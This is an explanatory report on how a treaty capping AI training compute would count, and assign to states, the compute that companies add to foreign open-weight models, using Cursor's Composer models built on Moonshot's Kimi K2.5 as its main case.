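# Which state answers for compute added to foreign and open-weight AI models

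## Why is it unclear who should account for a modified model?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and training a large language model can take more than 10²⁴ of them. Several proposals for an international treaty on AI would set a compute cap, an upper limit on the training compute of any one model or training run. A cap is simple to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish in its own country, but much harder when that company publishes the model, a company abroad downloads it and continues the training, and the chips used are in a third country. It is then unclear which state should count the operations, and whether it should count only those from the later training or the original ones too. No treaty capping training compute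 is in force, so none has had to settle this.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a computer combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training means adjusting those numbers until the predictions improve. The text goes in as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. For each token the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change. That makes six, and so the usual estimate is

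C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. PPC Land, in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, gives a worked case from the European Commission's guidance to developers: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is what the formula yields.

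Counting only active parameters makes a large difference. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (8 out of 384 in this case). About 32 billion parameters are active for any given token. Moonshot trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the successor model, so 6ND gives about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure more than thirty times too high.

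Another way to count compute is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the operations each chip performs per hour. PPC Land describes another of the Commission's examples, a model with only 1 billion parameters that used 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100 processors, for a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This hardware count is attractive for a treaty because an inspector can count chips and hours without seeing the training data.

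### What "further training" covers

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training comes first and usually has the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. Continued pre-training repeats this procedure on an already trained model with new data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

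Kimi K2.5 went through all of these. Moonshot started from Kimi K2, trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, then fine-tuned it and applied reinforcement learning. By 6ND, the extra tokens took another 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the first 15 trillion, before counting the image-processing component or the later stages. Because the same company made both models, nobody needed to divide the total between two accounts.

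The names of the training stages are imprecise. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes the second 15 trillion tokens as "continued pretraining", while the technical report puts the same work under "joint pre-training". A treaty that counted one and exempted the other would treat the same compute differently depending on which name was used.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to define what counts as training compute. The model has to generate its attempts before anyone can grade them, and generating text takes operations that change no parameters. Moonshot trained K2.5 to direct a group of sub-agents, which are models working in parallel on pieces of a larger task. The sub-agents stayed frozen during that training, so they used compute but only the coordinating model learned. Whether their operations count as training compute is a matter of convention, and there is no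 agreed convention. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, note a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training or also later training and even running the finished model. The answer matters more for a company that modifies someone else's model than for the company that built it, because a modifier may do no pre-training, and its compute would then be counted as zero if only pre-training were included.

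### Weights that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. Moonshot released K2.5 this way. The American chipmaker Nvidia now offers the model to its own customers, and states on its *Kimi-K2.5* page that it neither owns nor developed it. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a user unconnected with the original upload has a copy titled *Kimi K2.5*.

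Copying an open-weight model's files costs almost nothing. If Moonshot deleted its own upload, the other copies would still work, and the company could not recall them. Someone in another country could also train one of those copies further without Moonshot knowing.

Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, built its coding model Composer 2 on K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on data made up mostly of code. Most of that stage's compute went into sequences of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief round of fine-tuning. Cursor then used reinforcement learning. K2.5 is the base model and Cursor is the modifier. The operations that went into K2.5 are the original compute (B), and Cursor's own operations are the added compute (M). Cursor trained on Nvidia's B300 chips in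 an 8-bit number format. Chips do 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so an inspector calculating M from Cursor's chip-hours would also need to know the format.

### Why the drafts cap compute

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a government would rather limit what a model can do than how many operations went into it. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation with its own draft agreement. MIRI's objection to capability limits is that nobody knows what a model can do until training is over, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and so is unlikely to exceed a compute limit by accident, and outsiders can check compute by monitoring chips. MIRI calculates that sixteen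 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so training faster would take many more chips, which are harder to hide.

MIRI argues that compute only roughly tracks capability, because better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model from fewer operations. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, with newer data pointing to a faster decline. Researchers understand the link between compute and capability fairly well for pre-training but much less well for later stages. This matters for modified models because a modifier may carry out only those later stages.

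Scholefield and colleagues found proposals with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some have several tiers, with oversight starting at one level and a ban at a higher one. Thresholds in existing law classify models rather than ban them. For instance, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model able to generate language or images is "general-purpose". The maker of a general-purpose model takes on certain duties, whereas exceeding a treaty's cap would be prohibited.

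Even a cap on individual models needs an account for each state, because states are the parties to a treaty. This account, called a ledger, records the training compute counted against the state under the cap.

Governments do not yet need to settle who accounts for a modified model, because an agreement to limit frontier AI is still some way off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts towards one as "still in very early stages", and the diplomacy of autumn 2026 supports that description. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026), while President Xi called at the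 same talks for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). On 30 November Britain announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (British Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact's four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but do not include a limit on training compute.

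### One model and three states

Cursor's case involves a Chinese developer and an American one. If a modifier in Cursor's position had also rented its chips in a third country, three states would be involved: the releasing state, whose developer trained and published the base model; the modifying state, to which the modifier belongs; and the host state, where the chips are located.

Suppose a treaty caps each model at 10²⁵ FLOP. One company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10²⁴ more, so each company's own training is under the cap. If the treaty counts only the added compute, the modifier accounts for 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the cap. If it counts the whole model, the modifier accounts for 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the cap. A treaty could also ignore modifications below a certain size. The European Union uses such a threshold to decide when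 a modifier takes on a provider's duties, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, puts the indicative figure at one third of the original compute. With that threshold in the treaty, the modifier would account for nothing, because it added only 31 per cent. Whether the modifier breaches the cap therefore depends on which rule the treaty adopts, and that choice has no technical answer.

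Besides the amount of compute, people discussing the case will ask which state is "responsible" for the run, and that word can mean at least three things.

The question can be one of bookkeeping, about which state's records should include the compute. An entry does not imply wrongdoing, and a state with many entries may be in full compliance.

The question can be about control, meaning which state has to prevent or report the run. A state can have this duty even when the run is below the cap. MIRI's draft, for example, allows training runs somewhat below the cap only if the developer declares them and gets approval beforehand. A state that let such a run go undeclared would have failed in its duty, even though the treaty permits that amount of compute.

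The question can also be which state has breached the treaty if the total exceeds the cap. Under international law, conduct counts as a state's act only if it meets the test for attribution, and a private company's training run does not meet that test merely because the company is from that state. Recording the run under that state in a ledger would not change this unless the treaty's text provided for it.

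Different states could be responsible for counting the added compute, reporting the run, and supplying the figure for the original compute. The host state can see the building and its power lines and can send someone to switch off the machines, but it may have little idea whose model is running. The modifying state can order the company to open its records wherever the chips are. The developer in the releasing state knows the original compute best and may be the only one with the exact figure. A treaty could coherently count the added compute toward the modifying state's total, require the host state to report the run, and ask the releasing state only for the original figure, though other divisions are possible. If a draft treaty uses one word for all three jobs, each state can claim that the responsibility belongs to another.

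How much this matters depends on how the treaty is enforced and who signs it. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the parties cannot shut down each other's chips, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under that kind of treaty, a violation would do a state little harm if nobody could attribute it to that state. Finke also assumes that the NATO countries and China sign while some states with lesser but real capacity do not. If the host state in the example were one of these, it would keep no ledger and owe no report, and the other parties would learn of the run only if the treaty's duties still applied to the company's work abroad.

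## How much compute do developers add to models released abroad?

Most developers who modify an open-weight model add a tiny fraction of the original compute, but a few add several times as much. The clearest example is Cursor, which launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming its base model. Within days, after users spotted references to Kimi, the company confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's K2.5. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Composer 2.5 followed in May, built from the same checkpoint (saved copy of K2.5's parameters), and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's own share of the compute at 85 per cent.

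These shares give the ratio of added to original compute without anyone needing to know either amount. If the base supplied a share s of the total, then

M/B = (1 − s)/s

which is 3 for Composer 2 (s = 0.25) and about 5.7 for Composer 2.5 (s = 0.15). The first ratio is rough, because "about a quarter" could cover anything from 20 to 30 per cent, and M/B would then lie between 4 and 2.3. Even at the low end, the American modifier spent more than twice as many operations on the model as its Chinese developer had.

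### What the added compute bought

In its *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor names three candidates for the base, all from Chinese developers: K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 scored highest on a test of programming knowledge, with 83.2 per cent against 79.2 for GLM-5 and 68.9 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model did better at tracking a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and its efficiency on the company's systems. The choice was close enough that Cursor could plausibly have used another Chinese company's model, which would have had a different B.

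After the continued pre-training, Cursor used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The model attempted each task several times, and no task was reused. To find out whether the first phase helped the second, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It gave copies of the model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after reinforcement learning. A treaty that counted only one of the two phases would leave out compute that contributed to the result.

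Cursor then compared Composer 2 with K2.5 in its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. On two public tests, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7 (Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work) and from 65.1 to 73.7 (SWE-bench Multilingual). Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness, so part of the improvement is probably familiarity with Cursor's tools. Moonshot had reported higher scores for K2.5 than Cursor obtained, 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and, in a different harness, 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Compared with those figures, Composer 2 gained 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench but almost nothing on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Composer 2 on both tests, with 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

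### From shares to operations

A cap needs absolute numbers, and Cursor has given only shares. Moonshot has published enough to estimate B, however. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens and 32.6 billion active parameters, slightly more than the rounded figures in the later report on K2.5. K2.5 added about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula, C = 6ND, then gives

B ≈ 6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (30.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

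If M/B is 3, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make Composer 2, for a total of 2.4 × 10²⁵. For Composer 2.5, it added 3.4 × 10²⁵, for a total of 4.0 × 10²⁵. At the chip speed used in MIRI's figures, the compute added for Composer 2 would occupy about 7,000 H100s for a month. On these estimates, K2.5 falls below a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the compute Cursor added exceeds it for both models.

If Cursor went back to Moonshot's checkpoint for Composer 2.5, the company's total added compute is the sum for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports that reading by describing Cursor as repeating its Composer 2 recipe, starting from K2.5's open weights. A cap on each model would apply to each run separately, but a state's ledger would have to include both.

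### How uncertain the estimate is

The figure for B understates the total compute because it leaves out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the K2.5 checkpoint had already been through when Moonshot released it. The formula above covers neither. The figure also overstates the compute used on some of the 15 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5* includes in that total a stage that trained only the image encoder, the component that turns pictures into something the language model can process. The encoder is far smaller than the language model, so each token in that stage took much less compute than the formula assumes.

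Moonshot also started that encoder from a foreign model, Google's SigLIP-SO-400M vision model. The compute involved is presumably trivial next to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it makes Moonshot a modifier too, and a full account of Composer 2 would include work by an American company, then a Chinese one, then another American one.

Most of the uncertainty in M comes from the phrase "a quarter". eWeek reports it as a quarter of all the compute behind the final model, whereas The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports it as a quarter of the pre-training. Taken literally, the second version would make M larger, because Cursor's continued pre-training alone would be three times Moonshot's pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. By the usual formula, that would be more than 90 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe for a data mix made up mostly of code. eWeek's version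 is better supported, because Cursor's later figure of 85 per cent also refers to compute and explicitly includes reinforcement learning.

Cursor also hasn't explained what it counted as the base's compute. If it counted only the training on 15 trillion tokens that turned K2 into K2.5, and left out K2 itself, B was about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three times that is 8.8 × 10²⁴, which would put the compute added for Composer 2 just under 10²⁵ instead of well over it. The compute added for Composer 2.5 would still be about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Whether Composer 2 would breach a cap of 10²⁵ on added compute alone could therefore depend on what Cursor counted.

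Cursor's side of the ratio is just as unclear, because the company has not said whether its figures include the compute spent on generating attempts during reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and made some of them by having an agent delete a feature from working software so that the model could learn to rebuild it. It also ran the model with hints inserted where the model had gone wrong, and trained the version without hints to match the version with them. Making the tasks and running the hinted version both take operations, and a developer could reasonably count those operations as training or leave them out.

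Token counts would not be enough to determine M, because 6ND becomes inaccurate for long sequences. The formula omits most of the operations used for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, and these operations grow with the length of the text. Kimi Team calculated that at 128,000 tokens, doubling the number of attention heads (the units that make the comparisons) would raise the operations needed to run the model by 83 per cent. This implies that the heads already account for roughly five sixths of the operations at that length. Coding sessions are long, so an inspector who applied 6ND to Cursor's token counts could greatly underestimate M.

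Counting chip-hours avoids that problem but brings back the one about number formats. Cursor used two formats during reinforcement learning, a 4-bit format for much of the prediction and an 8-bit format for calculating the corrections. An inspector would need to know how the time was divided between them.

M may also have no final value. Cursor trains Composer with what it calls online reinforcement learning. It deploys a version of the model, uses customers' reactions as the reward signal, and ships an improved version several times a day, so a declaration made on launch day would soon be out of date. The same operations both serve paying customers and produce training data, and a treaty would have to classify them as one or the other.

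### One training run in several places

Cursor's production training job used graphics processors in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other firms, generated the attempts for reinforcement learning on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the model's parameters to shared online storage. Each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the current model, without a direct connection to the training machines. The changes came to only a few gigabytes, although the model has about a trillion parameters.

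Cursor has not published how the operations were divided between the two continents. If generating attempts counts as training, some of M belongs to a run hosted in Europe, and there may be more than one European host state. If it does not count, the European clusters contributed nothing to M, even though the model's learning depended on attempts generated there. A European inspector would have found machines producing text, as machines serving ordinary customers also do.

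Cursor also got the base model through Fireworks. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used K2.5 on Fireworks' platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". This case is easier than an anonymous download because Moonshot could have passed on a figure for B through the chain of contracts.

### The more usual case

Cursor's ratios are exceptional because most modifiers have far less data and money. When a modifier trains all of a model's parameters on ordinary text, N cancels out, so M/B is approximately the number of new training tokens divided by the number of original ones. Fine-tuning K2.5 on 50,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 0.0003 per cent of B. Continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens of a language in which the base model performs poorly would be a much more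 ambitious project, but would still add only 0.3 per cent. To add a third of B, the modifier would need about 10 trillion tokens, which very few organisations have.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because the model produces its own training text and the modifier needs only tasks and a way to score the results. Cursor has not said how it split M between the two phases, but reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for a ratio of 3 or more.

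The table compares Cursor's two products with the other modifications described above. The figures for B and M are estimates, and the ratios for Composer are based on the compute shares that Cursor reported.

| Model and base | Releasing state | Modifying state | B (FLOP) | M (FLOP) | M/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5 | China | United States | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | about 3 |
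| Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5 | China | United States | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | about 5.7 |
| Cursor's experimental models, from Qwen3-Coder-30B | China | United States | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Kimi K2.5's image encoder, from SigLIP-SO-400M | United States | China | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Kimi K2.5, from Kimi K2 (same company) | China | China | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁴, before post-training | about 1 |
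| Hypothetical language adaptation of Kimi K2.5, 100 billion tokens | China | any | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²² | 0.003 |

### Newer models and larger bases

Cursor has since stopped building its most capable models on Moonshot's base. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times the total compute, which would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July, its first model since acquiring Cursor. The two had trained it jointly, and they later trained Grok 4.7 on what Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes as a new and larger base. When two American companies train a model from scratch, there is no question of how to divide its compute between China and the United States.

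However, Cursor promised in *Introducing Grok 4.5* to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size. It did not say which existing models, if any, these would be built on.

Moonshot's models have also grown. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to its entry in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Each training token therefore takes about 3.2 times as many operations as it did for K2.5. If Moonshot used the same 30.5 trillion tokens, training K3 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier that added as much compute to K3 as Cursor added for Composer 2 would then have an M/B of slightly less than 1, compared with Cursor's 3.

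## Should the account hold the added compute or the whole model?

Cursor spent about three times the original compute on Composer 2, whereas a developer adapting the same base to another language might spend 0.3 per cent of it. A treaty would need one counting rule for both. Suppose a modifier receives a model on which others have already spent B, and spends a further M. The entry E in the modifying state's ledger could then follow any of three rules:

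- Added-compute rule: E = M
- Whole-model rule: E = B + M
- Threshold rule: E = 0 as long as M ≤ t. Above t, E becomes M or B + M, depending on the treaty.

The threshold t can be a fixed number of operations or a share of B. If a model passes through several companies, each company's B includes all the compute that earlier companies added.

For Composer 2, the added-compute rule gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the whole-model rule gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, a third more. For the language adaptation, the two figures are 2.0 × 10²² and 6.0 × 10²⁴, which differ by a factor of about 300. The choice of rule therefore matters most to small modifiers, who are the majority.

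### MIRI's lower limit for modifications

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to the added-compute rule. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any run after pre-training, as well as any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect.

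That addition solves the problem with the names of training stages. If a company trained K2.5 on 15 trillion more tokens after the agreement took effect, the work would count as post-training, whatever the company called it.

Under Article IV, each party agrees not to conduct, or permit within its jurisdiction, any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP or any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need advance approval. Inspectors would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations in the developer's format, whichever is higher. An 8-bit or 4-bit operation therefore counts in full, so Cursor's use of low-precision training would not reduce its count.

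These limits apply to M and exclude the compute already in the base, because the base may already be far over the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. They argue that nobody can feasibly stop people from using those models, but governments can stop large modifications. Under MIRI's explanation of its thresholds, people can accordingly keep using older models of any size and post-train them up to the lower limit. If the draft had combined the whole-model rule with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, K2.5 would have been at six times the cap before anyone modified it, and even brief fine-tuning would have been a breach.

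A limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow K2.5 to be trained on about 510 billion more tokens by the usual formula, using 1.7 per cent of its original compute. The language adaptation would be allowed, subject to approval, while Composer 2 would use 180 times the limit. Because the limit is fixed, its share of the original compute falls as base models use more compute, to about half of one per cent for Kimi K3.

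In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say the lower limit is meant for AIs that predate the agreement, but the definition treats any run that follows pre-training as post-training, whatever the model's age. A company that trained a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP could then use only 10²³ FLOP for a reinforcement learning run, and the same limit would apply to anyone who modified that model abroad. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, so negotiators would have to decide whether they intend the lower limit to cover new models.

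### Counting the base, and the teacher as well

The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes the opposite approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He starts from what he calls the compute causal graph, the set of all computations that could have changed a model's output if their results had been different. He defines a model's training compute as the total for that set. For a fine-tuned model, this is B + M plus any computation used to prepare the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, the total also includes the compute used to train the teacher. If a developer trains several models and discards some on human judgement, the discarded ones don't count.

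This would settle some of the questions Cursor's figures leave open. The operations used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning and to make synthetic tasks would both count, since both affected the final parameters. But Aguirre applies the definition recursively. If another AI wrote the tasks, the total also includes that AI's training compute and the compute used to produce any synthetic data it was trained on. The counting stops only where a human has made a significant change to the input, and Aguirre doesn't say how much change is significant. If a modifier trained on a few thousand examples written by a frontier model, the total could include that model's entire training compute, which might be thousands of times what the modifier used.

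Aguirre's broad definition is workable because the cap he suggests is high, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Composer 2.5, at an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would use 4 per cent of that, not counting the compute used to train any teacher models. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same definition would put almost any model that learned from a large teacher in breach.

### Counting nothing below a line

Threshold rules spare regulators from tracking every small modification. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that fine-tuning usually uses less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for pre-training, and that Hugging Face lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. They were writing about an American reporting order that the government has since rescinded. They worried that a developer could keep a model just below the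 reporting threshold and then build it up through fine-tuning that nobody counts.

They recommend ignoring fine-tuning compute up to 15 per cent of the original and counting it towards the threshold above that. The figure comes from data in DeepMind's Chinchilla study on how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as compute rises. The loss varies by about 1 per cent through chance alone, so an improvement has to reach about 2 per cent before one can be 95 per cent certain that it is real. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, the required increase is

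0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 per cent, which they round up. So 15 per cent is the smallest addition with a detectable effect on general prediction, and has nothing to do with danger as such. The Chinchilla data also come from pre-training, and fine-tuning on specialised data need not follow the same curve.

The European Union sets its threshold much higher, at one third of the original compute, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Compute need not be the only criterion. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, an article on the European rules, proposes a hybrid legal test to determine which modifications are substantial.

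Pistillo and Villalobos expect their 15 per cent threshold to exclude small organisations, because 15 per cent of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost more than 15 million dollars. That holds only for a base model of that size. For K2.5 the threshold is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which a well-funded start-up could exceed, since MIRI puts the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars. A percentage threshold also exempts more compute when the base model is larger. One third of Kimi K3's estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 6.3 × 10²⁴, so under a one-third threshold a modifier could use more compute on K3 than Moonshot used for all of K2.5 and record none of it in the account.

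### What the other drafts leave open

Most treaty proposals don't address modification. A 2023 treaty text by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, one of the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues review, would regulate systems from 10²¹ FLOP and ban them above 10²⁴ FLOP. It has no provision on fine-tuning or post-training. Both thresholds apply to the compute required to develop a system, which most naturally means all compute from the first pre-training run onwards. On that reading, the text sets a whole-model rule. A modifying state could argue that its company required only M, since the base was free to download.

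That argument would never arise for the largest open-weight models under the Miotti-Wasil draft, which bans possessing and using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP as well as developing them. No party could lawfully keep a copy of K2.5, let alone train it further. The ban is consistent, but it would require every party to find and delete files that anyone may have copied, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible.

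*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, this time without the Miotti-Wasil draft. Four set a strict cap on training compute: MIRI's at 10²⁴ FLOP, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and Aguirre's proposal and *A Narrow Path* (by Miotti with different co-authors) at 10²⁷. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the number open. Only MIRI's has a strict limit for post-training. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, but it gives no FLOP figure for them. MIRI's objection to capability limits applies to this requirement.

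### Three modifiers in three states

Suppose a developer releases a base model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as K2.5. A company in state X trains it with another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the result. A company in state Y downloads that version, adds the same amount and publishes again, and a company in state Z then does the same with Y's version. Training the final model has taken 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The table gives each state's entry in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, with the threshold set at one third of the compute used to train the model each company received.

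| State | Operations performed | Added-compute rule | Whole-model rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing state | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| X | 1.8 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Y | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Z | 1.8 | 1.8 | 11.4 | 0 |
| All four | 11.4 | 11.4 | 34.8 | 6.0 |

If each model were capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, only the whole-model rule would put any state over the cap, namely Z. Under the other two rules, all four states' accounts would stay within the cap, even though a model available on the internet exceeds it by 14 per cent.

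The threshold rule fails here because the three additions equal 30, 23 and 19 per cent of the compute each company started with. All three would cross a 15 per cent threshold, and if crossing it meant counting the base model's compute too, the entries would be the same as under the whole-model rule.

MIRI's limits would have stopped the chain at X, whose run is 18 times the size allowed for post-training. The limit is low enough to stop X's run without anyone adding up the chain's total. If negotiators raised the post-training limit to 2 × 10²⁴, the chain could continue through as many states as wanted to join.

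### Double counting

The whole-model ledgers in the example add up to 34.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute the chips performed, because they count the original 6 × 10²⁴ four times, X's contribution three times and Y's twice. The overcount can be far larger for open-weight models, because many parties can modify the same base at once. If K2.5 had as many modified versions as Llama, the whole-model rule would produce entries totaling at least 4.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly all of it from repeatedly counting training that Moonshot did once.

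Economists avoid the same double counting in national accounts. If they added up every firm's sales, the steel in a car would count once when the steelmaker sold it and again when the carmaker sold the car, so they add up only the value that each firm contributes. The added-compute rule likewise counts only the training compute that each developer adds. Inspectors can also check the resulting totals against a state's chips, since its true total can't exceed the compute its companies' chips could have performed in the time. A reported total far above or below that limit would therefore be informative. This comparison is useless with whole-model entries, because a state with hardly any chips can have an enormous total.

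Whether the double counting does harm depends on what the treaty limits. If it caps each model but not states, nobody has a reason to add the entries together, and the total of 34.8 has no consequences. If states have overall allowances, operations performed abroad, possibly years earlier, could use up most of a government's allowance.

The threshold rule, by contrast, undercounts. Its ledgers omit 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 47 per cent of the compute used to train the final model.

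### Starting from someone else's large model

Under the added-compute rule, the compute already in a base model doesn't count toward a company's cap. With a cap of 10²⁵, a company that trains from scratch must stop at 10²⁵, while one that starts from K2.5 can end up with a model whose total training compute is 1.6 × 10²⁵. If the second company publishes its model, a third can take it to 2.6 × 10²⁵. The cap would limit the compute added at each step but not the model's total, and companies would have good reason to build on foreign models even when they would have preferred to train their own.

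Scher and colleagues' draft has the same asymmetry on a different scale. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but anyone may take K2.5 and bring its total to 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the limit on new models. MIRI accepts this because the old models would exist anyway. Modifiers may add only a small amount of compute, so most of the advantage comes from the compute already used to train the old model.

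The whole-model rule removes the advantage. A developer modifying K2.5 would have 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP left under a cap of 10²⁵, the same as Moonshot. But the rule also blocks all further training of a base model that is already over the cap. On the estimate above, K3 used 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers in treaty countries could not train it even to correct a fault or make it refuse dangerous requests, while developers elsewhere could. A state that stayed out of the treaty could publish a model just over the cap, and companies in treaty countries would be able to use it but not change it.

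### Splitting the work

A company can get around a rule that limits each run separately by dividing its training into several runs or sharing it with companies elsewhere. Neither the definitions nor Article IV in MIRI's draft has a clause that adds successive runs together. In their notes on the definitions, Scher and colleagues describe the Article IV thresholds as concerning the "total operations used to train an AI", so they may have had a cumulative count in mind. But the articles themselves limit each run, so on that wording a company could stop after 9 × 10²² FLOP, save a checkpoint and start a new run from it. Twenty such runs would add 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as X added in the example, without any of them breaking the limit.

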